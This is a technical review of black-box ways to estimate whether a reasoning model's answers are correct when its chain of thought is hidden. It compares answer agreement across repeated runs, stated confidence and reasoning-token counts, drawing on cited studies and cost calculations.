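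Pinocchio's probabilities need correction before use on a new model. On four open models that it hadn't seen, the ECE was 0.259, and it fell to between 0.06 and 0.08 after a correction fitted on 100 labelled answers. Even with good ranking, reviewers still have to check many answers. In a simulation with three models from the training set, which got roughly half of the questions right, reviewers who started with the least confident answers had to check 79% of all answers to bring overall accuracy to 95%.

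## Does agreement between repeated answers still indicate that a reasoning model is right?

Agreement still helps separate a reasoning model's right answers from its wrong ones, but users can't read it as the probability that an answer is right. In tests on open models, reasoning made a wrong answer more likely to recur on another run. On hard multiple-choice questions, hosted models also often give the same wrong option in almost every run.

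### How to count the answers

A user of a model with a hidden chain can compute the agreement score in four steps:

1. Send the same question K times, each time as a new request.
2. Keep only the final answer from each response.
3. Group the answers that are equal.
4. Divide the size of the largest group by K.

If ten runs on the same question return 12 seven times, 15 twice and 20 once, the method selects 12 and gives it a score of 0.7. Each run samples a new chain of thought, so the share of runs that end in an answer a estimates P(a | q), the probability of a given the question q, averaged over all possible chains.

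A program can group answers that are numbers or option letters, but a second model has to group free-text answers by meaning, and it can make mistakes.

The agreement score is coarse when there are few runs. With ten runs it moves in steps of 0.1, and with three it can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) used 20 samples per question for most of its models but only three for DeepSeek-R1. The minimum score also depends on the number of answer options. With four options and ten runs, at least three runs must agree, so the score is at least 0.3 even if the model is guessing.

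Users have little control over how much the runs vary. Gani and colleagues restarted runs of open models from the middle of the chain, but users can't do this when the chain is hidden, so they have to repeat whole runs. Where the provider fixes the temperature, they also can't raise it to get more varied answers. They can still change the wording of the question or the order of the options.

### What more runs can correct

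Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, split the expected error of an agreement score into two parts. Let p be the probability that the model gives a particular answer in one run, and let c be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If p̂ is the share of n independent runs that gave the answer, then

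$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat p - c)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(p - c)^2}_{\text{model error}}$$

The error p̂ − c is the sum of p̂ − p and p − c. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross term is zero because p̂ equals p on average. The mean squared error is therefore the variance of the share p̂, which shrinks as n grows, plus (p − c)², which depends only on the model.

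Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, so that p = 0.9 and c = 0:

| Runs | Estimation error | Model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.81 | 0.819 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.81 | 0.8109 |

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time. A user who sends the question ten times will see that answer at least eight times in 93% of cases, and all ten times in 35%. Ninety more runs would reduce the error by less than 0.01. If the model instead gave the right answer 90% of the time, the same counts would be equally likely, but the model error would be only 0.01.

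The formula applies to an answer chosen before the runs start, but the agreement score is calculated for whichever answer turns out most common. This inflates the score when the model gives two answers about equally often. If it gives each of them half the time, the more common answer in a set of ten runs accounts for about 62% of the runs on average, though more runs do correct this inflation.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a method that reduces the estimation error faster by adding up the model's probabilities for the chains it sampled. On four mathematical datasets, it performed as well as plain counting while using half as many samples. Users can't apply it to hidden chains because it needs the probabilities of the chains' tokens. In the 90% example, it would also leave the model error at 0.81.

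### Reasoning makes wrong answers repeat

The value of agreement therefore depends on whether reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat a wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two open models that can run with reasoning on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the results. With reasoning off, the models still wrote some working, about 1,400 tokens per question on average, compared with 6,300 with reasoning on.

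The experiment also included two reasoning models, Olmo-3-Think with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two ordinary ones, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times at a temperature of 0.6. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME and AMC, which contain math problems with open answers, and from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which offer four and ten options per question. A program compared each answer with the correct one and, on the multiple-choice sets, left out responses that named none of the options. Before this step, one model seemed to have given 20 different answers to four-option questions.

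To measure how often wrong answers repeat, Althoubi used a collision index, which is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random, are identical. If a model gave n wrong answers to a question, and n_a of them were the answer a, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if six of the eight answers are wrong, and the model answers 12 in four of them and 15 in the other two, the index is (4·3 + 2·1)/(6·5) = 0.47. The index is 1 if all the wrong answers are the same and 0 if they all differ. The table gives the average over all questions with at least two wrong answers.

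| Test set | Qwen3-8B: reasoning off | Reasoning on | Qwen3-32B: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. Four of the ten differences have 95% intervals that include zero, so the evidence is mainly that all ten are in the same direction. The comparisons are also not independent, because they come from two models of one family.

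The models got more questions right with reasoning on, so the questions that still had two wrong answers may have been harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that a model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.124.

The count of different answers is weaker evidence. On the mathematical sets, the models gave 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning as without. Part of this drop comes from better accuracy, because all the right answers to a question are the same.

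The other models mostly fit the pattern. On MATH-500, the index was at least 0.48 for every reasoning model and at most 0.44 for every ordinary one. Althoubi had predicted in advance that 0.45 would separate the two groups. But on GPQA-Diamond, the ordinary Gemma-3-27B repeated its wrong answers more often than either Olmo model.

The experiment doesn't show why reasoning has this effect. A chain of thought may help the model correct slips such as arithmetic errors, which differ from run to run, but not misunderstandings, which recur.

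Repeated errors hurt majority voting less than one might expect, because reasoning also reduced the number of questions that a model got wrong most of the time. On average across the two Qwen models, the share of questions with fewer than half of the answers right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers instead of a single one cut the error rate by about a quarter for both reasoning and ordinary models.

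### How well agreement ranks the answers of open models

Agreement ranked the answers of the Qwen models well in both modes, though somewhat better with reasoning off. These are its AUROCs:

| Model | Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-8B | The other four sets | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-32B | The other four sets | 0.893 | 0.830 |

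These results are the best evidence that agreement remains useful for reasoning models.

Part of the gap on the other four sets may come from pooling them. Without reasoning, the models got over 75% right on MMLU-Pro but only about 20% on AIME, where their wrong answers varied a lot. Agreement could then have a high AUROC partly because it separated the two sets. With reasoning, accuracy differed much less between sets.

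The effect of reasoning varied by question set. On GPQA-Diamond, it barely changed the AUROC (from 0.735 to 0.742 for the 8B model and from 0.772 to 0.773 for the 32B model). On MMLU-Pro, it lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.723 for the 8B model and from 0.868 to 0.771 for the 32B model. Averaged over all five sets, the four reasoning models in the study did slightly better than the four ordinary ones, counting Qwen without reasoning as ordinary.

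On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses also limit how well any score can do. Suppose that a model knows the answer to some questions and guesses at random on the rest. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is g, it knows a share K = (a − g)/(1 − g) of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,g}{a}$$

The factor of one half is there because no score based on the model's own output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Qwen3-8B with reasoning got 62.9% of GPQA-Diamond right, which gives an AUROC ceiling of 0.90. Its AUROC was 0.742, so lucky guesses explain only part of the shortfall from a perfect 1.0.

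Althoubi points out that the reasoning versions are further below their ceilings than the ordinary versions. But on GPQA-Diamond, which Althoubi treats as the decisive case, the AUROCs are nearly equal, so the larger distance comes almost entirely from the higher ceiling that goes with better accuracy.

Agreement fails most clearly when a model makes the same error in every run. In a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, summarised by Althoubi, fifteen samples were drawn per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors that were the same in every sample.

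Althoubi reports the ECE of a score that combines agreement with five other signals and gives agreement the largest weight, but not of agreement alone. On Olmo-3, the score's ECE was 0.097 when it was fitted on Olmo-3 and 0.343 when it was fitted on Gemma-3. Its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.870 to 0.837. A user who works out how agreement translates into accuracy for one model therefore shouldn't reuse that conversion for another.

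The six-signal score ranked answers no better than agreement alone on the four datasets it had not been fitted on. Weighting each run's vote by a confidence signal did not significantly beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. Several of these signals require token probabilities or hidden states, so users of hosted models lose little in these tests by having only the answers.

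### Hosted models on hard questions

There is less evidence from hosted models. Wei and colleagues found that, on SimpleQA, how often o1-preview gave an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct. Bahuguna tried to compare a hosted model with its thinking on and off, but the provider accepted the setting and ignored it.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three hosted GPT-4.1 models, which are not reasoning models. Fifty-three people on a graduate course had each put a set of GPQA and AIME questions to two models, or to one model with two kinds of prompt, 50 times per question. A smaller test ran three Claude models ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions.

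The Claude test comes closest to the situation of a user who can't see the chain of thought. The models reasoned internally even when the prompt asked for a direct answer, and Ding couldn't switch this off or control the temperature. The table shows the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right, and how often that answer was wrong when at least 80% of the runs agreed on it.

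| Model | Runs per question | Correlation | Wrong at 80% agreement or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50 | 0.35 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 0.20 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 0.29 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0.74 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 0.44 | 36% |

These correlations look lower than they are, because one of the two variables is just right or wrong. If no two questions had the same agreement score, a rank correlation ρ and a share π of right answers would give

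$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2\sqrt{3\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

With ten runs, many scores are tied, so the true AUROC is lower than the formula gives. The resulting upper limits are about 0.94 for Sonnet, which got 63% of the questions right, and 0.76 for Opus, which got 58% right. The limit for Opus is about the same as the AUROC that the open reasoning models achieved on GPQA-Diamond.

For Opus, agreement was at least 80% on 88% of the questions (about 42 of 48), but about 15 of those 42 answers were wrong. Opus's average agreement was 0.94, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.35.

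The difference between Sonnet and Opus is uncertain because the test was small. The 95% intervals for the correlation overlap, running from 0.54 to 0.90 for Sonnet and from 0.19 to 0.67 for Opus. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. All four models that Ding compared were marked wrong on the same six questions, and on one of those questions they all chose D where the key has B.

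Asking a second provider's model is only a partial remedy, because models from different companies can agree on the same wrong answer. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The count was 10 of 15 for Haiku and 6 of 12 for Opus, though the Opus result could be chance.

Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. A user can shuffle the options before each run and count answers by their content instead of their letter. An answer that wins only because of its position should then lose some agreement. This works at any temperature, though Ding didn't test whether the resulting score ranks answers better.

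The amount of reasoning may determine whether it makes agreement a better or worse signal. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to think step by step raised the correlation on GPQA from 0.26 to 0.38, a borderline improvement, and made almost no difference on AIME. Althoubi compared models that already wrote out their working with the same models writing much longer chains, and found that agreement was a slightly weaker signal with the longer chains.

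### Agreement beside stated confidence

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods on the same 500 questions from each of four datasets. For methods that need repeated runs, they drew five samples per question. TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and CoQA (questions within a conversation) have open-ended answers. For TruthfulQA, Wang and Zhang used the multiple-choice version.

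One of the four models, GPT-5-mini, is a reasoning model with a hidden chain of thought. Two are ordinary Qwen3 models. The fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2, can run with or without reasoning. Wang and Zhang don't specify which mode they used, or GPT-5-mini's effort setting.

They didn't test the plain agreement score. The closest method is semantic entropy, which uses all the groups of answers, not just the largest. The table compares it with other methods on GPT-5-mini by AUROC:

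| Method | Runs | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.787 | 0.831 | 0.682 | 0.755 |
| Probabilities for several candidate answers | 1 | 0.833 | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.817 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.708 | 0.749 | 0.693 | 0.659 |
| Similarity of answers to reworded questions | 5 | 0.786 | 0.807 | 0.716 | not tested |
| Stated confidence, averaged over runs | 5 | 0.789 | 0.856 | 0.727 | 0.802 |

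A single statement of confidence beat semantic entropy on three of the four datasets and nearly tied with it on the fourth. GPT-5-mini got about 95% of the CoQA questions right, so the AUROCs for that dataset depend on only about 25 wrong answers and are not very reliable.

For both ordinary Qwen models, by contrast, semantic entropy beat a single statement of confidence on all three open-answer datasets, for instance by 0.824 to 0.692 for Qwen3-30B on TriviaQA. Podolak and Verma also found that semantic entropy did better at equal token use, but they sampled its answers without reasoning.

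Two explanations fit the results for GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang suggest that it words the same answer in more varied ways, which makes its answers harder to group. It may also repeat its errors, as the open reasoning models did. Wording can hardly matter on TruthfulQA, where the model chooses from fixed options, and semantic entropy did worst there. But semantic entropy also trailed stated confidence on that dataset for the other three models, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

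The second row of the table shows the gain from a better prompt. The prompt asks the model to list several possible answers in one response, including "none of the above", and to give each a probability so that they add up to 1. With one run, this method ranked GPT-5-mini's answers better on every dataset than semantic entropy did with five runs. The prompt probably helps because the model has to weigh alternatives it would otherwise leave out of its visible reply.

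Wang and Zhang got the fourth row by sending the original question and four paraphrases, then measuring how similar the answers were. This ranked GPT-5-mini's answers better than semantic entropy did on all three datasets where they tested it. The method also scores similarity differently, so the improvement may not come from the paraphrases alone. Still, a user who can't change the temperature can use paraphrases to vary the runs.

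Stated confidence was also better calibrated than semantic entropy on GPT-5-mini, with an ECE of 0.010 to 0.118 compared with 0.139 to 0.159. Entropy is not a probability, so Wang and Zhang first had to convert it, and they had only 50 questions per dataset to fit such conversions.

Some of the best methods combine agreement with stated confidence. SteerConf runs the question several times, using prompts that call for different levels of caution. It multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of how stable that confidence is and by the share of runs that gave the most common answer. It had the highest average AUROC on the open-answer datasets, 0.826 over all four models. But its ECE on these datasets was between 0.20 and 0.44 for GPT-5-mini, probably because the model reacted too strongly to the most cautious prompt.

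A user who already samples several runs should therefore ask for a confidence in each one. Wang and Zhang averaged these confidences within each group of equivalent answers, which gave a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all four datasets for GPT-5-mini. Compared with a single stated confidence, averaging clearly raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA, but it also raised the ECE on CoQA from 0.010 to 0.108. Almost all of the CoQA answers were right, and a few disagreeing runs were enough to pull the average confidence too low.

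## Does the number of hidden reasoning tokens say whether the answer is right?

The number of reasoning tokens gives some indication of whether an answer is right. When the model, effort setting and kind of question stay the same, answers that took more tokens are usually wrong more often. In tests on open models, chain length ranked answers about as well as the model's stated confidence did. But the count isn't a probability, and it can mislead when the subject, setting or model changes.

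The number of reasoning tokens is often all that a user can see of a hidden chain. It comes with every answer, so the user doesn't have to change the prompt or repeat the question to get it. Zeng and colleagues found that longer chains were associated with lower accuracy in the models they tested.

Longer thinking could be correlated with errors because hard questions take more steps and models get them wrong more often. A model may also think longer because its current attempt is failing. If difficulty were the only cause, a user could use the token count to identify questions the model is more likely to get wrong, but not to choose between two answers to the same question.

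### Length compared with stated confidence

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested four open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six derive from Qwen2.5, so the ordinary Qwen models served as the comparison. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, including TriviaQA, SuperGPQA, several sets of medical questions, and census records used to guess whether a person's income was above a threshold.

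One prompt asked for a labelled confidence class, as Yoon and colleagues' prompt did, and another asked for a number from 0 to 100. The table gives the average AUROC over the ten datasets for the 32B models. The length score treats a shorter chain as a sign that the answer is right.

| Model | Labelled class: stated confidence | Length | Both | Number: stated confidence | Length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
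| Qwen2.5 (ordinary) | 0.679 | 0.573 | 0.673 | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
| iw-SFT | 0.710 | 0.756 | 0.771 | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.676 | 0.709 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| R1-Distill | 0.661 | 0.679 | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.746 |

For the reasoning models, reasoning length predicted correctness better than the labelled classes did, and either about as well as the numbers or somewhat worse. It did about as well when the prompt asked only for an answer. OpenThinker2's average was 0.735 with that prompt and 0.738 with the one that asked for a number.

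To combine the two signals, Devic and colleagues put them on the same scale and added them. If c is the stated confidence, t the length, and the bars and s denote the mean and standard deviation over the dataset, the combined score is

$$\frac{c - \bar c}{s_c} - \frac{t - \bar t}{s_t}$$

They report that this sum ranked answers best in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The sum can be computed without an answer key, because the means and standard deviations come from the confidences and lengths alone.

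The length score's AUROC varied widely between datasets. With the number prompt, it was between 0.726 and 0.841 on TriviaQA but only 0.571 to 0.601 on SuperGPQA, where the models got 39% to 46% of the questions right. On the census records it ranged from 0.564 to 0.693. Two people with the same details can have different incomes, so a model can't settle a question about income by thinking for longer.

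Devic and colleagues claim that reasoning training creates the signal, because length predicted the correctness of ordinary models' answers much less well. The evidence is mixed. With a third prompt, which asked for five guesses, length had an AUROC of 0.759 for the ordinary 32B model on TriviaQA, against 0.723 for R1-Distill. Althoubi found that length worked as well with reasoning switched off as with it on for open-ended mathematics, and attributes the difference to the answer format. The dispute matters little to someone using a reasoning model, since length carried some signal in the reasoning models either way.

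The experiments also limited each response to 4,096 tokens. A response that hits the limit before reaching an answer is both long and wrong, which would make the length score look better at predicting correctness than it is.

### Hard questions or failing attempts?

Devic and colleagues tested whether chain length merely reflects difficulty. They gave OpenThinker2 10,000 math problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, and computed the AUROC of length within each level. Length predicted correctness better than chance at every level, including the hardest. Correct answers also took longer as the problems got harder, so a long chain on a hard problem is not a strong sign that the answer is wrong. Problems within a level can still differ in difficulty, so the test doesn't fully remove its effect.

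Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) did this with two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 150 problems ten times, and the comparison used only problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong responses were longer than right ones by 5,541 tokens for the 1.5B model and by 5,910 tokens for the 7B model.

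In one of Devic and colleagues' training experiments, wrong answers on TriviaQA averaged 2,846 characters and right ones 795, but the medians were much closer, at 836 and 631. A few very long chains could account for the large gap between the averages, which exaggerates how easily a user could tell a typical wrong answer from a typical right one by its length.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, measured how well length separates answers to the same question. The study, from October 2026, sampled 16 chains for each of 500 mathematical problems from a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It left out chains that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without an answer, so they couldn't inflate the result. Mallappa computed the AUROC of length separately for each problem with both right and wrong answers, and averaged the results:

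| Problems | Problems with mixed answers | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 31 of 200 | 0.715 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96 of 300 | 0.636 |

Chain length therefore reflects more than the difficulty of the question, at least in this small model. But with an AUROC of 0.636, the wrong answer still had the shorter chain in more than a third of the pairs.

Filtering answers by length or by other scores did not consistently improve a majority vote. Mallappa kept only the best-scoring answers to each problem and counted the votes among them. On MATH500, accuracy was between 89.0% and 92.0%, compared with 92.0% when all answers voted. On GSM8K, it was between 87.7% and 93.3%, compared with 91.0%. A user who has sampled several answers therefore has little reason to discard the longest ones.

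The training algorithm may also explain long wrong answers. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method often used to train reasoning models, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the response's length, which can teach a model to make wrong responses longer. Devic and colleagues trained a 7B model with GRPO and with a variant that removes this incentive. Averaged over the ten datasets, the AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant. The incentive therefore doesn't seem to be the cause, but both gains were small.

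### What other scores add to length

If other confidence scores mostly measure length, a user who has only the token count loses little. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on three open reasoning models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. The median chain of thought was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, but the two distributions overlapped.

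They computed each score's AUROC on MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA, TriviaQA and a set of olympiad mathematics problems. They then divided each model's answers on each dataset into ten groups by length and averaged the AUROCs within the groups. A score that works only because wrong chains are longer should fall towards 0.5 in the second test.

| Score | What it needs | AUROC | Change among chains of similar length |
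|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Token count | 0.686 | −0.162 |
| TokUR | Model weights and five passes | 0.696 | −0.094 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.678 | −0.018 |
| DeepConf | Token probabilities | 0.678 | −0.018 |
| P(True) | A second request and token probabilities | 0.567 | −0.011 |

TokUR makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much the token probabilities vary. DeepConf averages the model's confidence in its tokens over a sliding window and scores the chain by one of the lowest window averages. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true.

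Length does worse in the second test because it can't rank answers that are about equally long. In the ordinary test, the token count from one response did slightly better than semantic entropy over ten responses. Semantic entropy kept nearly all of its AUROC in the second test, so it contains information that length doesn't. Using both would probably help a user who already samples several answers.

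Braun and colleagues also padded the chain with irrelevant text while keeping the question and answer the same. Each added token lowers a confidence score based on length, although the answer is no more likely to be wrong. This can also happen in ordinary use, for example if a user's new instructions make the model think longer about how to format its reply.

Mallappa got quite different results for DeepConf. Within a question, DeepConf's AUROC was 0.585 on MATH500 and 0.625 on GSM8K, no better than length alone. Mallappa then fitted a line that predicts the DeepConf score from the logarithm of the length, and ranked the answers by their actual score minus the predicted score. The AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than guessing.

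The cause is how DeepConf computes its score. Confidence drifts slowly over a chain, and a longer chain has more chances to reach a low point. In MATH500 chains of at least 6,144 tokens, the score over the first 6,144 tokens was 0.74 lower than the score over the first 2,048. When Mallappa shuffled the token confidences, which removes the slow drift, the score fell by only 0.15.

Braun and colleagues ranked answers to different questions from models with roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters, while Mallappa ranked answers to the same question from a model with 1.5 billion. Token probabilities may therefore provide information beyond the token count in larger models, which are closer to the ones most customers use.

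The words of the chain may not predict correctness much better than its length does. Devic and colleagues counted words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "however" in each chain. With the number prompt, this count had an average AUROC of 0.733 for OpenThinker2 and 0.725 for Skywork-OR1, compared with 0.738 and 0.721 for length. *SELFDOUBT* proposes a finer measure, which compares expressions of doubt with explicit self-checks, but users can't compute it when the chain is hidden.

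### How to turn token counts into a score

A user can rank a new answer's token count among past counts from the same model, at the same effort setting, on the same kind of question. If t is the new count and t₁ to t_m are the past ones, the score is the share of past counts that are higher:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[t_i > t]$$

The figures in this table are invented. They show ten past answers from one model at medium effort, five to factual questions about companies and five to math problems.

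| Order, shortest first | Company facts: tokens | Outcome | Mathematics: tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | right | 3,000 | right |
| 2 | 300 | wrong | 4,000 | right |
| 3 | 400 | right | 6,000 | wrong |
| 4 | 700 | wrong | 7,000 | right |
| 5 | 900 | wrong | 12,000 | wrong |

Suppose a new question about a company takes 350 tokens. Three of the five past counts in that column are higher, so the score is 0.6. A new math problem that takes 3,500 tokens scores 0.8, because four of the five past counts in its column are higher. The math answer took ten times as many tokens but gets the better score, because 3,500 tokens is short for that kind of problem.

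In each column, five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. If the user ranks all ten answers together, only 14 of 25 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC drops to 0.56. Pooling the two kinds of question removes most of the signal because the model thinks longer about mathematics, where it does better in this example.

A score of 0.8 means that 80% of past answers used more reasoning tokens, not that the answer has an 80% chance of being right. The score can be computed without an answer key. Converting it into a probability, as with stated confidence, requires many checked answers, far more than the five in the example.

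### When the score fails

Ranking answers by token count can fail when the subject changes. In Yi and colleagues' tests, the 7B model averaged 3,442 tokens on MathQA and got 83.3% right, but averaged only 1,528 on MMLU and got 66.3% right. A token threshold chosen on one set would not work on the other. In Althoubi's tests, ranking by length gave AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 within a domain, but these fell by 0.079 to 0.220 outside it.

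On some tasks, longer chains go with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tested how well models find causes and effects in texts, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false relationships. Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model, scored 0.50 on the quarter of its answers with the shortest chains and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. Most of the other models also did slightly better with longer chains, although the correlations were weak. Longer chains may help when a text has many relationships to find. Before relying on the token count, a user should therefore check on questions with known answers that shorter chains are better for the task.

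Token counts from one effort setting also can't be used to judge answers from another. Higher effort produces longer chains, and it raised accuracy on GPQA in Mei and colleagues' tests. A user who mixed low-effort and high-effort answers might therefore find that answers with longer chains were right more often, even if those with shorter chains were right more often within each setting.

A cap on tokens removes the differences in length among the longest chains, because every chain that reaches it has about the same count. In Mallappa's experiment, 17.7% of the MATH500 chains reached the limit. It's best to treat a response that hits the cap as missing, not as a low-confidence answer. When Mallappa simulated lower caps to save tokens, majority votes became much less accurate, because the caps removed long chains that would have reached the right answer.

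A provider can update a model so that it thinks for less time without getting more answers wrong. Yi and colleagues trained their models to do this by rewarding responses close in length to the shortest correct one. On mathematical tasks, the 7B model's responses became 62.1% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 7.1 points. If a provider made a similar change, almost every new answer would look short compared with the old counts, and a user who takes a low count as a sign that the answer is right would trust wrong answers too much. Users should discard their old counts after every update, and a sudden shift in the typical count may mean they missed one.

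Users also can't verify the token count because the chain is hidden, so they have to trust the provider's figure or, with Anthropic's models, their own estimate. A small, constant error in that estimate wouldn't change the ranking. But if the provider changed how it counts tokens, the scores would shift even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

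## What does sampling cost when one answer takes thousands of tokens?

Ten sampled answers cost about ten times as much as one, because the model writes a new chain of thought for every run and the user pays for each. At 20 dollars per million output tokens and 10,000 tokens per run, ten runs cost 2 dollars, while asking for a stated confidence adds about a tenth of a cent. Stopping once the runs agree can cut the bill by half or more on easy questions, but it saves less on hard ones and makes the agreement score coarser.

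### The price of another run

If a user sends a question K times, the bill is

$$\text{cost} = K\,\bigl[\,T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + (T_{\text{reason}} + T_{\text{ans}})\,p_{\text{out}}\,\bigr]$$

where T counts the input, reasoning and answer tokens of one run, and p is the price per token. The reasoning tokens belong with the answer tokens because OpenAI bills hidden reasoning as output. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, a guide to a service that gives access to many providers' models, describes the same rule. Anthropic includes reasoning in its count of output tokens.

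Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens. Suppose a question has 500 tokens and each run produces 10,000 tokens, nearly all of them hidden. Each run then costs 0.2 cents for input and 20 cents for output, so output accounts for almost the entire cost.

The table shows how more runs improve the estimate if the model gives its most common answer 80% of the time. With K runs, the standard error of that answer's measured share is √(0.8 × 0.2 / K).

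| Runs | Cost (dollars) | Standard error of the agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | no score |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 20.00 | 0.04 |

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Going from ten runs to a hundred costs another 18 dollars per question and reduces the estimation error in Zhou and colleagues' decomposition, but not the model error.

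Asking the model to state its confidence is far cheaper than sampling. A 20-token line costs 0.04 cents, and 200 extra tokens of instructions cost 0.08 cents. Making the model think about its certainty for another 500 tokens adds one cent. Wang and Zhang found that GPT-5-mini's stated confidence mostly ranked answers better than semantic entropy over five runs, and five runs would cost a dollar at these prices.

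The price of sampling depends heavily on the model. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 40 dollars per million output tokens, so ten runs of 10,000 tokens cost 4 dollars. On Claude Haiku 5.5, at 50 cents per million, they cost 5 cents. But agreement among a cheaper model's answers is evidence about that model's answers, so a user who wants to check an answer from Opus needs runs of Opus.

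The cost of a run depends as much on its length as on the price per token, and users can't know the length in advance. OpenAI's range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens works out to between under a cent and a dollar or more per run, at 20 dollars per million tokens. Since wrong answers tend to follow longer chains, sampling is likely to cost most on the questions the model is most likely to get wrong.

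A cap on output tokens limits the bill, but OpenAI warns that a run may reach the cap while the model is still thinking. The customer then pays for the reasoning and gets no visible answer, so the run adds no vote to the agreement score. OpenAI recommends that customers starting out reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. With that cap, the output of a single GPT-6.2 Astra run can cost up to a dollar.

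### Waiting time, discounts and caching

Parallel requests shorten the wait without changing the price. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, a run of 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds, and ten runs in a row take nearly 17 minutes. If all ten start together, the user waits only for the slowest, which can still take much longer than the average run. For example, if nine runs use 8,000 tokens each and one uses 28,000, the average run takes 100 seconds, but the user waits 280 seconds.

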